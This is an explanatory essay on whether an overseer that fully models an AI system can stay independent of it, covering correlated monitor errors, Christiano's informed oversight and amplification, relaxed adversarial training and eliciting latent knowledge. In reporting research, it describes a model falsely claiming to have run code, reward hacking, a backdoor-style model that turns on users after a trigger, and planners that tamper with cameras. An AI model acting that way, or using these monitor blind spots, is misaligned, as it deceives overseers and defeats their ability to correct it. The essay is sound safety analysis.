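# Can an Overseer That Fully Models an AI System Stay Independent of It?

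## What an independent overseer is, and what it means to model an AI system completely

AI oversight means checking whether an AI system behaves acceptably, either during its training or while people use it. The *overseer* does the checking, and may be a person, another AI model, or a person working with one. The system being checked is the *target*. In most of the research, the target is a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time.

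An overseer that knows little about its target misses much of what the target does. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3.6-27B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, claimed to have executed code that it had never run, and maintained the claim when a user asked about it. Someone who sees only the conversation may be unable to tell that the claim is false. The natural remedy is to give the overseer more information about the target's internal computation, habits, and likely behaviour in other situations. Taken far enough, this remedy produces an overseer that reproduces the target, either because it runs on the same network or because its developers trained it to do what the target does. Such an overseer may repeat the target's mistakes or share its aims, and therefore approve behaviour it should flag.

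Software engineers know a milder form of this trade-off. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) compares several options for where to place a team that checks critical software. A team inside the developer's company learns faster and costs less because its staff already know the system. But it shares the developers' environment and culture, so it is prone to overlooking what they overlooked.

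### What a monitor can read

A language model is a neural network, a very long chain of arithmetic. Its *weights* are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes while turning an input into an output, so they differ with every token. *Fine-tuning* is further training that adjusts a trained model's weights for a new purpose.

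A cheaper kind of fine-tuning leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, an *adapter*. The usual design is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where a layer of the original network multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, the layer with an adapter computes

h′ = (W + (α/R)·BA)·h

W stays frozen, and training adjusts only the two thin matrices B and A. Their narrow dimension is the rank, R, and α sets how strongly the addition counts. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of rank 32 adds 262,144, or 1.6%. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) adds a switch that keeps the adapter off while the target does its work and turns it on only when the monitoring question begins. The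 same network can therefore serve first as the target and then as the overseer.

A *transcript monitor* sees only the target's input and output text. It is often a second language model instructed to look for misbehaviour. Sometimes the text includes the target's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This gives the monitor more information, but the advantage may not last. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* cites evidence that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable, and Oldfield and colleagues point out that future models may not write any.

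A *white-box monitor* also reads the target's internal computation. The simplest kind is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property. For example, the probe in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) classifies whether a model relied on a hint in its prompt. An *explainer model* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary words, which makes it more flexible than a probe. A *full-model monitor* can access all of the target's weights and activations. Developers hope that all three will have *privileged access*, an advantage in predicting or explaining a model that comes from being that model or reading its internals.

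Researchers usually evaluate monitors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a monitor gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.0. Suppose a monitor gives two bad cases scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two good cases scores of 0.5 and 0.1. It ranks three of the four possible pairs of a bad and a good case correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't determine which score should trigger an alarm. It also doesn't show which cases a monitor gets wrong, so two monitors with an AUROC of 0.9 may fail on the same cases or on different ones.

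### Faithful modelling

To "model" a system can mean anything from having a rough idea of it to running a duplicate. Control theory, the study of how devices such as thermostats keep a system behaving as desired, gives the word an exact meaning. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states informally that a good controller incorporates a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track. Under his theorem, a controller must contain a faithful copy of the outside system if it tracks perfectly, receives correction from outside only when tracking slips, and is coupled to that system closely enough to tell its states apart, and if the whole arrangement settles down from any starting point.

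What "faithful copy" means here is simple to write down. Each system has a set of states and an update rule that turns the present state into the next one. System A faithfully models system B if there is a map f from B's states to A's states that meets two conditions:

- It commutes with the updates. Updating B and then translating the result into A's states gives the same answer as translating first and then updating A. In symbols, f(b(x)) = a(f(x)) for every state x of B, where b and a are the two update rules.
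- It is one-to-one. No two states of B translate into the same state of A.

For example, the target could be a counter that goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0. The overseer is a lamp that changes from red to amber to green and back to red, and f sends 0 to red, 1 to amber and 2 to green. If the counter is at 1, updating it gives 2, which translates to green. Translating first gives amber, and updating the lamp then gives green too. The two routes also agree from 0 and from 2, so the lamp models the counter faithfully, and anyone who sees its colour knows the number. If the lamp sticks at green, the routes no longer agree from 2, because the counter goes to 0, which translates to red, while the lamp stays green. In that case f is still one-to-one but no longer commutes with the updates, so the lamp is no longer a model of the counter.

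The one-to-one condition separates a faithful model from a coarse one. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a model more loosely, as a map that commutes with the updates but may send many states to one. An overseer that records only "even" or "odd" for a counter running from 0 to 5 satisfies this definition because its record flips correctly at every step, but it cannot distinguish 1 from 3 or 5. Most working monitors are coarser still. A probe for deception, for example, reduces the state of a whole network to one score and has no update rule.

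Wonham's requirement about telling states apart is also relevant to transcript monitors. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post from the Dovetail research fellowship, frames the requirement as whether someone who knows the rules and watches only the controller's states could work out where the whole system began. Suppose an observer of the three-state counter sees only a light that is on at 0 and off otherwise. A single "off" could mean 1 or 2, but two consecutive readings identify the starting state, since "off, on" must have begun at 2 and "off, off" at 1. Watching behaviour for long enough can therefore substitute for looking inside, provided that every internal difference eventually shows up in behaviour, but it may show up too late to be useful to an overseer.

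The theorem is weak evidence about real overseers. It assumes deterministic systems and perfect regulation, but language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, and no monitor is perfect. Baltieri and colleagues find one of the standard assumptions hard to motivate even within control theory. The definition is still useful because it shows what complete modelling would involve. A second copy of the target's weights, running on the same input with the same random choices, trivially meets both conditions because each number in one copy corresponds to the same number in the other. Such a copy is the easiest faithful model of a network to build, and there are limits on how completely any other model could predict the network.

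### Predicting and judging

Suppose state 2 of the counter opens a valve that should stay shut. The lamp turns green exactly when the valve opens, so it predicts the openings without error. But nothing in the lamp's colours or update rule marks green as bad, so someone has to add that judgment.

The same holds for a *simulator*, a model that developers build or train to reproduce or predict what a target would do. If the target flatters its users, a perfect simulator produces the same flattery. If asked whether flattery is acceptable, it gives the same verdict the target would give on itself. The standard of judgement therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as a person, a written rule, a set of labelled examples or a different model.

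Control theory formally separates a controller's model from its goal. In Baltieri and colleagues' version, a regulation problem consists of an environment, the thing to be regulated, and a set of target states. The target states specify what the controller is supposed to achieve, and they are given as part of the problem; the theorem does not derive them from the model. An overseer with a faithful model can also hold a standard, since a one-to-one map allows it to have more states than the system it models, and some of the extra states could record approval or alarm. But that standard has a separate origin and may contain errors that perfect prediction would not correct.

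An overseer can also know what a system should do but be unable to tell what it is doing, like a safety inspector who knows that a valve must stay shut but cannot see it. Oversight needs both kinds of knowledge, and an experiment showing that an overseer predicts its target well tests only the second.

### Three senses of independence

An overseer can be independent of its target in its errors, its training or its aims. Its errors are independent if the two systems go wrong on different cases. Its training is independent if its weights come from a separate training process and did not start as a copy of the target's. Its aims are independent if it does not pursue the target's goals and would not cover for the target.

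This division is new to this comparison of cases, and others divide the subject differently. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit of an AI system from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, how few technical components the auditor and target share, and how hard the evidence would be to falsify. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. The National Research Council divides independence into technical, managerial and financial, and warns in its account of technical independence that tools shared by checkers and developers can mask errors. Both schemes also cover the organisation around the overseer. The comparison here concerns the overseer's own aims, which matter especially when the overseer is a model with the same weights as its target.

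Independence of errors is the easiest to put into numbers. Let two checks each miss a fraction p of bad cases, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, running from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Correlation is covariance divided by the variance, which for a miss that occurs with probability p is p(1−p). The covariance is the chance that both miss, less the p² that chance alone would give. Rearranging,

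P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1−p)

With p at 10%, p² is 1% and p(1−p) is 9%. Out of 1,000 bad cases, one check lets 100 through. Adding a second check cuts this to 10 if the errors are independent and to 55 if their correlation is 0.5. If the errors are identical, all 100 still get through. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same arithmetic to a target and its auditor, where a joint miss is a fault that the target commits without noticing and the auditor overlooks.

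The gap between independent and perfectly correlated failures widens as checks are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. For the cases in between, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey statistics, in which n reviewers with pairwise correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure above two.

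Correlations of this size occur in practice. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents sorted some 82,000 test cases and got 19.3% and 19.7% of them wrong. If their errors had been independent, both agents would have been wrong on 3.8% of cases. They were both wrong on 13.4%, a correlation of 0.61. More than half of the combined system's errors were on cases where the agents agreed, so a person who reviewed only their disagreements would not have seen those errors.

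Training an overseer separately does not guarantee that its errors will be independent of the system's. The classic evidence comes from ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system, with instructions not to discuss the work. When the programs ran on a million random test cases, 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet several programs failed on the same case far more often than independence predicts, and on some cases eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected this would happen, because some parts of a problem are harder and people tend to make the same mistakes there. Language models seem to show a similar pattern. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the votes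 of nine model judges from seven families amounted to roughly two independent votes.

The calculations above assume that misses are accidental. A target that has its own aims and knows something about its overseer can choose the cases on which the overseer fails, so a miss rate measured on random test cases is a poor guide to the cases that matter. An overseer that shares those aims is worse, because it could detect the misbehaviour and pass it anyway. Whether an overseer shares the target's aims doesn't depend only on whether the two were trained separately. The overseer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* runs on the target's own weights with an adapter, so its training is not separate in the sense above, but its developers reward it only for accurate answers about the target. It is hard to tell from its test accuracy whether that reward is enough to give it different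 aims, because an overseer with the target's aims might score equally well.

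## Paul Christiano's overseer that knows everything the agent knows

Paul Christiano, a founding member of OpenAI's safety team, wanted an overseer that knows everything its target knows. He was mainly concerned with *reinforcement learning*, in which training shifts an agent (his word for the target) towards actions that receive higher numerical rewards. If the overseer sets the rewards, the agent learns to do what the overseer rates highly, even when the rating is a mistake. To prevent such mistakes, he turned to overseers that share the agent's weights and overseers made from copies of the agent.

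### The informed oversight problem

An overseer can be smarter than the agent and still reward bad actions. Taylor et al. (2016) included this problem, under the name "informed oversight", among eight research topics. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) states it formally. A strong overseer B has a utility function U that assigns a value to each possible output. A weaker agent A produces an output y and receives as its reward B(y), the overseer's estimate of U(y). Pursuing this reward amounts to pursuing U only if A cannot predict where the estimate will be wrong. A often can predict this, because B has not done all the reasoning that A did in choosing y.

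For example, A might solve a Sudoku puzzle and output only part of its solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds don't match A's part, so it can't tell whether that part belongs to any full solution. Or B might need to give higher scores to cat pictures without hidden messages. If it can't detect the messages, it has to give every picture the same score.

In Christiano's early example, an agent that is supposed to write something original plagiarizes a book. The agent knows which book it copied, but the overseer would have to search all books to find it. He later used a higher-stakes example, an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. The overseer may see every bit that crosses an interface and still learn almost nothing, because a sequence that looks harmless can cause a lot of trouble.

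In an exchange with a reader, Christiano argued against giving a low reward to every action the overseer doesn't understand. Some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent that never takes them will lose to agents whose developers are less careful. Nearly every action also has some consequences the overseer understands and some it doesn't, so actions can't be cleanly divided into those it understands and those it doesn't.

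Another option is to reward the agent for explaining its actions. William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that the reward for the explanation conflicts with the reward for the action whenever a good explanation would lower the overseer's opinion of the action. The remaining option is to let the overseer see the agent's thoughts, but jessicat notes that the overseer then has to understand something about how the agent's mind is built. Access to the agent's training data doesn't remove that need, because training adjusts the agent's weights over a vast amount of data, and nothing guarantees that an overseer studying the same data by explicit methods would learn everything the agent learned.

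### Ascription universality

By January 2019 Christiano had a preliminary definition of an overseer that knows enough. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he calls a question-answering system *ascription universal* if it is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation. The computation can be any kind of program, including one that trains a neural network and then uses it.

The definition first needs a way to say what each side believes. A's beliefs are the answers it gives, assuming it answers honestly. C may be hiding something or may not answer questions at all, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, an observer can watch a chess program's moves, assume it is trying to win, and infer which lines of play it expects to succeed. An observer can also check how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the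 number 101 and would have output 0 had 101 been composite, then in some sense it knows that 101 is prime.

Ascribing a belief to a program is unreasonable if the reasoning needed to reach that belief happens in the ascription rather than in the program. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question does not believe Fermat's Last Theorem just because it answers "yes" when asked about it. Christiano gives no exact test for which ascriptions are reasonable, and he calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition.

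Next comes what it means for one set of beliefs to be better informed than another. Greater accuracy on every question is too much to ask, because even a true piece of evidence makes some beliefs worse. Someone who learns that the road is wet may wrongly conclude that it rained, when in fact a street cleaner passed. So Christiano defines the comparison from the viewpoint of a judge with beliefs of their own. Let E be the judge's expectations, E₁ the overseer's and E₂ those ascribed to the agent. E₁ *dominates* E₂ if

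E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs. The left side is the judge's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the judge, having learned the same thing, expects the overseer's estimate to be. Whatever the judge finds out about what the two believe, the judge's best guess is the overseer's.

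Suppose X is 1 if an email attachment is malicious and 0 if it is safe. The judge learns that the overseer puts the probability at 0.9 and the agent at 0.2. The right side of the equation is 0.9, so under dominance the judge must also say 0.9. If the agent's answer lowers the judge's estimate to 0.7, the equation fails, because the judge thinks the agent knows something the overseer has missed.

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, since some computation will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore defines a family of overseers, with one overseer A[C] for each computation C, and wants each to be only slightly more powerful than its C. He bases this on the universal Turing machine, a general-purpose computer that can run any other machine's program with a modest slowdown. The family is universal if, for every C, A[C] dominates every reasonable ascription of beliefs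 to C.

Such an overseer would, in theory, solve the informed oversight problem. Suppose the reward for an action is the overseer's expectation of U, and the agent always takes the action with the higher reward. If the agent picks action a over action b, the overseer expects a to be better. The judge adopts the overseer's expectations even after hearing the agent's, so the judge also expects a to be better. In the plagiarism case, the agent knows its story comes from an old book, so the overseer knows too and gives the story a low reward.

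The equation describes whom the judge trusts, which may not be who is right, so the guarantee is only as good as the judge. Christiano accepts this, conceding that if C devises a plan to trick A[C], dominance means that the judge doesn't expect the plan to succeed, which is weaker than knowing that it will fail. The definition also allows an overseer to earn the judge's trust with arguments that are convincing but wrong.

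The definition requires the overseer to have aims independent of the agent's, since a judge who suspected the overseer of covering for the agent would not take its answers at face value. But the definition offers no method for obtaining such aims, and it does not require separate training.

Christiano distinguishes two ways to obtain A[C], which differ in how much the overseer shares with the agent. In the idealized version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. One candidate is a *debate*, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Perfect debaters would need no access to C, because they could find any relevant consideration themselves. Another is HCH (Humans Consulting HCH), an imagined tree of copies of one person, each of whom answers a question by passing parts of it to further copies.

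Real debaters are imperfect, so the practical version lets A[C] use C as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, the debaters share weights and activations with that network throughout its training. This lets them use what the network has learned without rediscovering it, but it means they aren't trained separately from the network.

### Poker tells and a simulated room

Christiano works through some cases to see whether such an overseer is possible. In each, C searches for a program f that correctly answers a set of past questions, then applies f to new ones.

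In the simplest case, f reasons by deduction. Suppose the questions are about poker, and f starts from axioms such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", makes a few deductions and gives an answer. The statements it derives count as C's beliefs. An overseer with access to the past questions can test the axiom. For example, the overseer might start by giving the axiom a 10% chance of being true. Suppose its predictions would be right in 80% of hands if it is true, and in 50%, the same as guessing, if it is false. If they were right in 16 of 20 past hands, a result about 47 times more likely with a true axiom than a false one, Bayes' rule raises the axiom's probability from 10% to 84%. The overseer can then follow f's deductions and reach the same conclusions.

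This overseer has checked the agent's reasoning for itself, but using the agent's data. If Bob had hay fever on the nights when those hands were played, the data would mislead them both.

The second case is harder. Suppose f answers questions by simulating a room atom by atom, and the room contains two people, Alice and Bob. A simulation that accurate arguably contains extensive knowledge about them, such as whether Bob is about to leave. The overseer can confirm the physics as it confirmed the axiom, by checking past predictions. But it still can't tell from the positions of atoms whether Bob is about to leave. Running its own copy of the simulation wouldn't help, just as the lamp's perfect tracking of the counter did not show which state was bad.

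The overseer needs a *bridging hypothesis*, a rule that translates arrangements of atoms into facts about people. Christiano suggests searching over possible rules and keeping one that explains further facts about the people, or that fits what is already known about them. A rule that implies Bob regularly vanishes and reappears would do badly. Christiano hopes this search is not much harder than the original search for f. The simulation had to explain facts about people to be selected, so it should already contain part of the translation.

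A still harder case involves reasoning that people don't use. Christiano imagines a stock-market forecaster that fills in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and reads its forecast from one entry. Each row corresponds to some fact about the world, but the rows aren't labeled, so the overseer has to work out what they mean from the success of the forecasts. Christiano thinks a sufficiently sophisticated Bayesian probably could, though he describes the discussion as speculative. Computations that "just work" like this worry him more than an agent that designs better ways of reasoning, because such an agent has reasons to trust its new design, and an overseer that understands the agent can learn those reasons.

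Christiano doubts that anyone could yet build the overseer. His practical candidates include debaters trained jointly with C, and HCH with tools for reading C's internals. He thinks none of them is plausibly universal without additional mechanisms, even if the idealized versions are. It remains open whether sharing weights or reading internals is enough to recover what the network knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) returned to that question in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a trained reporter. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tests a version of the shared-weights idea with an adapter.

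### Overseers made from copies

*Iterated amplification* is Christiano's plan for keeping the overseer ahead of the agent as both improve. It starts with a weak model, which a human can oversee alone. Once the model is useful, the human uses several copies of it as assistants, divides hard questions among them, and oversees the next round of training with their help. If M is the current model, Amp(M) is the human together with the copies. In the version based on imitation, training minimises

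L = E‖M(x) − Amp(M)(x)‖

which is the average difference, over questions x, between the model's answer and the group's. The improved model then supplies the copies for the next group. A group can divide up a problem and spend longer on it than a single model can, so it should know more than the model it oversees.

The overseer consists largely of earlier versions of the agent, and the agent has learned to answer as they do, so the overseer's training is not separate from the agent's. Only the human comes from outside, and one defender of the scheme expects the human to stop taking part fairly quickly, leaving copies of the model to consult one another.

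An overseer that knows everything the agent knows may still fail to predict what the agent will do later. Suppose an agent behaves well until it learns that someone has factored RSA-2048, a product of two very large primes, and then turns against its users. The agent may not have this plan in mind during training, so there may be no belief for the overseer to discover. Testers can't trigger the behaviour either, because they would have to factor the number first.

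Christiano's remedy is to let an adversary, a model trained to look for failures, describe a dangerous situation without producing it. The description is a *pseudo-input*, such as "any input in which RSA-2048 has been factored". The overseer then judges from the agent's internals how the agent would behave in that situation. The adversary's descriptions have to be restricted, because every agent would fail on "any input in which the agent kills everyone".

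Evan Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which came out of his research at OpenAI with Christiano as a mentor. The method is meant to prevent a model from performing well in training and then behaving "unacceptably" on some input after release. Hubinger takes his standard of acceptable behaviour from Christiano. The standard has to be strict enough that developers would be content with a model that always met it and earned a high average reward, but not so strict that it makes training much harder. Hubinger adds a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the training objective, and the amplified model calculates the penalty by inspecting the unamplified version.

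A pseudo-input makes the estimate possible without a working example of the failure. If a situation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising, and the model would misbehave in half of such cases, the risk from that source is 1 in 2,000. The amplified model may still misjudge this, even though it seems well placed to make the estimate because it should know everything the unamplified one does. People have all of their own knowledge and still mispredict how they would act in an emergency. Hubinger concludes that such guarantees depend on progress in *transparency*, meaning tools that show how a network arrives at its behaviour.

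The case for the whole scheme is an argument by induction:

- A human with good tools can understand the first, simple model and confirm that it behaves acceptably.
- If a model is acceptable, a group of its copies is acceptable too, and knows more than the model does.
- Training changes the model a little at a time, so the group can still understand the next model and reject it if it has gone wrong.
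- Whatever passes inspection is acceptable and can supply the copies for the next group.

A commenter on one of Christiano's posts about reward design asked why the third step was safe to assume. The scheme's defender replied that he would be fairly surprised if future training methods were not smooth in this way. The commenter was less sure, because humans sometimes improve things in leaps and a future method might too. A model could then surpass its overseer in a single round.

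If any round fails, the argument stops working for every later round, because the faulty model supplies the next overseer. If each round has a 99% chance of preserving acceptable behaviour given that the last one did, a 20-round chain has an 82% chance of success. At 95% per round, that chance falls to 36%. Nobody knows the real rates. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) is a first attempt to quantify failures in chains of overseers, using four games in which a weak "Guard" model oversees a stronger "Houdini". Christiano's overseer is meant to be better informed than the agent it oversees, so these results may not carry over to his scheme.

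Christiano also considered having the copies check one another and vote. Suppose a computation turns malicious with probability ε, and checking it takes k times as much computation and goes wrong with probability kε. A majority vote of three checks then reduces the failure rate to on the order of (kε)². With ε at 0.1% and k at 10, a single check fails 1% of the time, while at least two of three fail only 0.03% of the time. This assumes that the checks fail independently. If an input that misleads one copy also misleads the others, the vote fails as often as a single check.

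### Flaws that training finds by itself

The same commenter's more basic objection was that the agent may not be trying to deceive anyone. Christiano's main hope for security was that the overseer would be smarter than an agent trying to deceive it and would have some access to the agent's thoughts. An agent following some line of thought on an unrelated subject could still happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. Training would reinforce that line of thought because it earns a high reward, and the overseer would find no hostile plan when it looked inside the agent.

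The defender called this a real concern but replied that the overseer could inspect the history of training as well as the finished model. If an attack takes at least r rounds to develop, the group built from one model can examine the next r models in sequence, and developers can retrain from just before the attack began. He also argued that an uncertain overseer is no disaster, because developers can retrain the agent to be more transparent, and that many attacks would exploit something the agent knows and the overseer doesn't, a gap that informed oversight closes. He expected the training process to be much less intelligent than the model, so he thought the most worrying attacks would come from the model.

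The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that ruling out one class of attack helps little unless someone can list all the classes, and that a stupid process with enough computing power will eventually find every flaw. The defender agreed that it was "still a very open question" how the overseer would catch every attack.

I think the commenter has the better of this exchange.

Informed oversight gives the overseer whatever the agent knows, but in this case neither of them knows about the flaw. An overseer made from copies of the agent is also unlikely to notice a blind spot that all the copies share. Inspecting the history helps only if some stage of it looks wrong to the overseer.

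*Towards formalizing universality* contains a more promising reply. Christiano grants there that a search over many computations may find one that tricks A, and proposes that the overseer should then dominate the entire process, including the search. Hubinger reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Training could compress a search for chances to betray the developers into something like a lookup table. Nobody would ascribe beliefs to a lookup table, so an overseer of the finished model alone could miss the search. Including the whole process makes C much larger, so A[C] has to be slightly more powerful than an entire training run, not just the trained model.

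Recent experience supports the commenter's premise that training finds flaws in whatever assigns the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) reports that *reward hacking*, where a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, has become substantially worse and more sophisticated as developers have scaled up reinforcement learning. This evidence is about reward-based training in general and does not test an overseer with the access Christiano describes.

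The risk may be smaller if the agent learns by imitation. The commenter was much more optimistic about a version of amplification that trains the model to copy the group's answers and uses rewards only for oversight. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a similar distinction in a table of subjective risk ratings. For imitative amplification, it rates the agent's ability to exploit its helper models as high, its incentive to do so as low, and the overall risk as medium. It rates both the incentive and the overall risk as high for debate and other methods that reward the agent.

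Christiano kept the central idea in a later discussion with a critic, where he described a planning model and a set of supervisor models with access to the planner's internals. Developers randomly sample the planner's decisions, and the supervisors evaluate them. This process has to be good enough that if the planner knows people would reject an action on reflection, the action will predictably get a low reward. The critic expected AI systems to start representing concepts in ways that interpretability tools can't read, and expected this to lead to catastrophe. Christiano thought that developers could test in advance how much this happens, and that the methods most vulnerable to it were unappealing anyway. Such a test needs questions for which developers can already establish what the planner knows.

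## A reporter trained to reveal what a model knows

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described a simple case of the problem of using a network's knowledge, which they called *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). A network has learned a plain fact about the world, and its developers, who can read everything it computes, want a true answer to a question about that fact. The knowledge is latent because the network uses it but does not output it.

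### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with cameras and too many mechanisms for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part, the planner, searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest. People rate the video because they can't follow the actions.

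The planner can therefore choose a bad sequence of actions without intending to deceive anyone. A sequence that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera gets as high a rating as one that stops the robber, and a wide enough search will find it. Adding cameras helps only until the search finds a sequence that tampers with all of them. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it could not have predicted what the cameras would show afterwards.

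Christiano and colleagues want to access that representation with a *reporter*, a second output branch attached to the predictor. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening, and it learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers train it on cases that people can label with confidence. For instance, they could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger AI takes over and people can no longer tell what happened.

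### Two reporters with the same training score

To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human judge both reason with *Bayesian networks*. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. Observing some variables changes the probabilities of the rest. The two networks need not have the same variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the judge has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

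A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and gives the matching answer. A *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person would believe after seeing them. It could read the rest of the predictor's computation but does not need it.

A case from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows where the two part. A robber steals the diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera, and the screen plays a film of the room with the diamond still in it. On the first attempt the screen takes one second to go up, and on each later attempt it takes half as long. Suppose the camera records 25 frames a second, one every 0.04 seconds. The fifth attempt takes 0.0625 seconds, so at least one frame catches the screen on its way up. The sixth takes about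 0.031 seconds and can fall entirely between two frames. Asked whether the diamond is still in the room, the reporters answer as follows:

| Case | What the video shows | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | The diamond | In the room | Yes | Yes |
| Attempts 1 to 5 | A screen going up, then the diamond | Stolen | No | No |
| Attempt 6 | The diamond | Stolen | No | Yes |

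People can label the first two rows, so those can go into the training set, but both reporters get them right. Nobody can label the third row from the video. Access to the predictor's internals doesn't help, because both reporters have it and the training score doesn't depend on whether they use it.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem harder. If people miss a theft and label the night as uneventful, training penalizes the direct translator for its correct answer and rewards the human simulator for repeating the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, because the problem is hard even with them.

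### Errors shared with the judge

The human simulator is not independent of the people who labelled its training data, even though it is attached to the target's own computation. It misses the same thefts as they do, so consulting it gains nothing. A direct translator that rarely erred, and erred on different cases from people, would catch most of the thefts they miss. The planner makes the human simulator's blind spots worse because it searches for action sequences that people rate highly, including thefts they can't see.

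The direct translator depends on the predictor instead. If the predictor wrongly predicts that the robber will fail, the translator will report that the diamond is safe. This is acceptable in ELK, since its purpose is to find out what the predictor knows. People still supply the standard that the diamond should stay where it is.

An overseer that shared a target's aims would know about the theft and conceal it, whereas a human simulator would give the same answer whether or not the theft took place. Training the overseer separately, the usual precaution against shared aims, would not prevent the second failure, because a separate network trained on the same human labels could become a human simulator just as easily. Christiano and colleagues still expect the remedies for the two failures to overlap. A model that behaves well in training only to seek power later also scores as well as an honest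 one, so in both cases developers need some reason for training to favor the honest model.

### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues use a game to look for such a reason. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a conceivable situation in which it produces a bad reporter. One plausible failure is enough to reject the strategy, however rare it might be. They chose this strict standard because they fear that methods that work on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to invent others.

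The builder's first idea is to have someone other than the observer write the labels. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits number 9. The observers check numbers 7, 12 and 90, and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observers gives the wrong answer in this case, while a direct translator gives the right one.

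But a third kind of reporter also answers correctly. It reasons as a person would, but more thoroughly, and checks all 100 weaknesses. It fails only when an attack relies on something no person knows, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. The operator can't stage such an attack, so the training set contains no examples of one.

The builder can then give the operator AI assistants, trained by debate or by amplification. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and work as intended. Even so, the assistants extend human knowledge by something like science, in steps that people can follow. The predictor acquired its knowledge by *gradient descent*, the automatic adjustment of weights that makes up most of a network's training. For some kinds of knowledge, gradient descent may need far less compute. A network might learn to predict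 how proteins fold with a fraction of the compute needed for a system that could also explain why. A solution to ELK must use little more compute than training the predictor alone, and within that limit the assistants might never learn everything the predictor knows. The reporter could then simulate a human who has these assistants, and miss whatever that human would miss.

This counterexample matters for Christiano's earlier hope for an overseer that knows everything the agent knows. Copies of the agent can make the judge better informed, but a reporter that learns to predict that judge will share its remaining limits.

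### Penalties on the reporter

The other strategies keep the same labels and penalise some feature of the reporter's computation that is expected in a human simulator but not in a direct translator.

Complexity looks like such a feature. A human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, whereas a translator needs only a rule for finding each concept inside the predictor. The breaker responds by enlarging the predictor. The simulator stays the same size because people haven't changed, but the translator may have to grow to relate people and rooms to molecules, then atoms, then fields. Suppose the simulator takes a million numbers to specify and the translator for a small predictor takes 10,000. If the translator doubles in size each time the predictor becomes more elaborate, it reaches 1.28 million after seven doublings, and the complexity penalty then favours the simulator.

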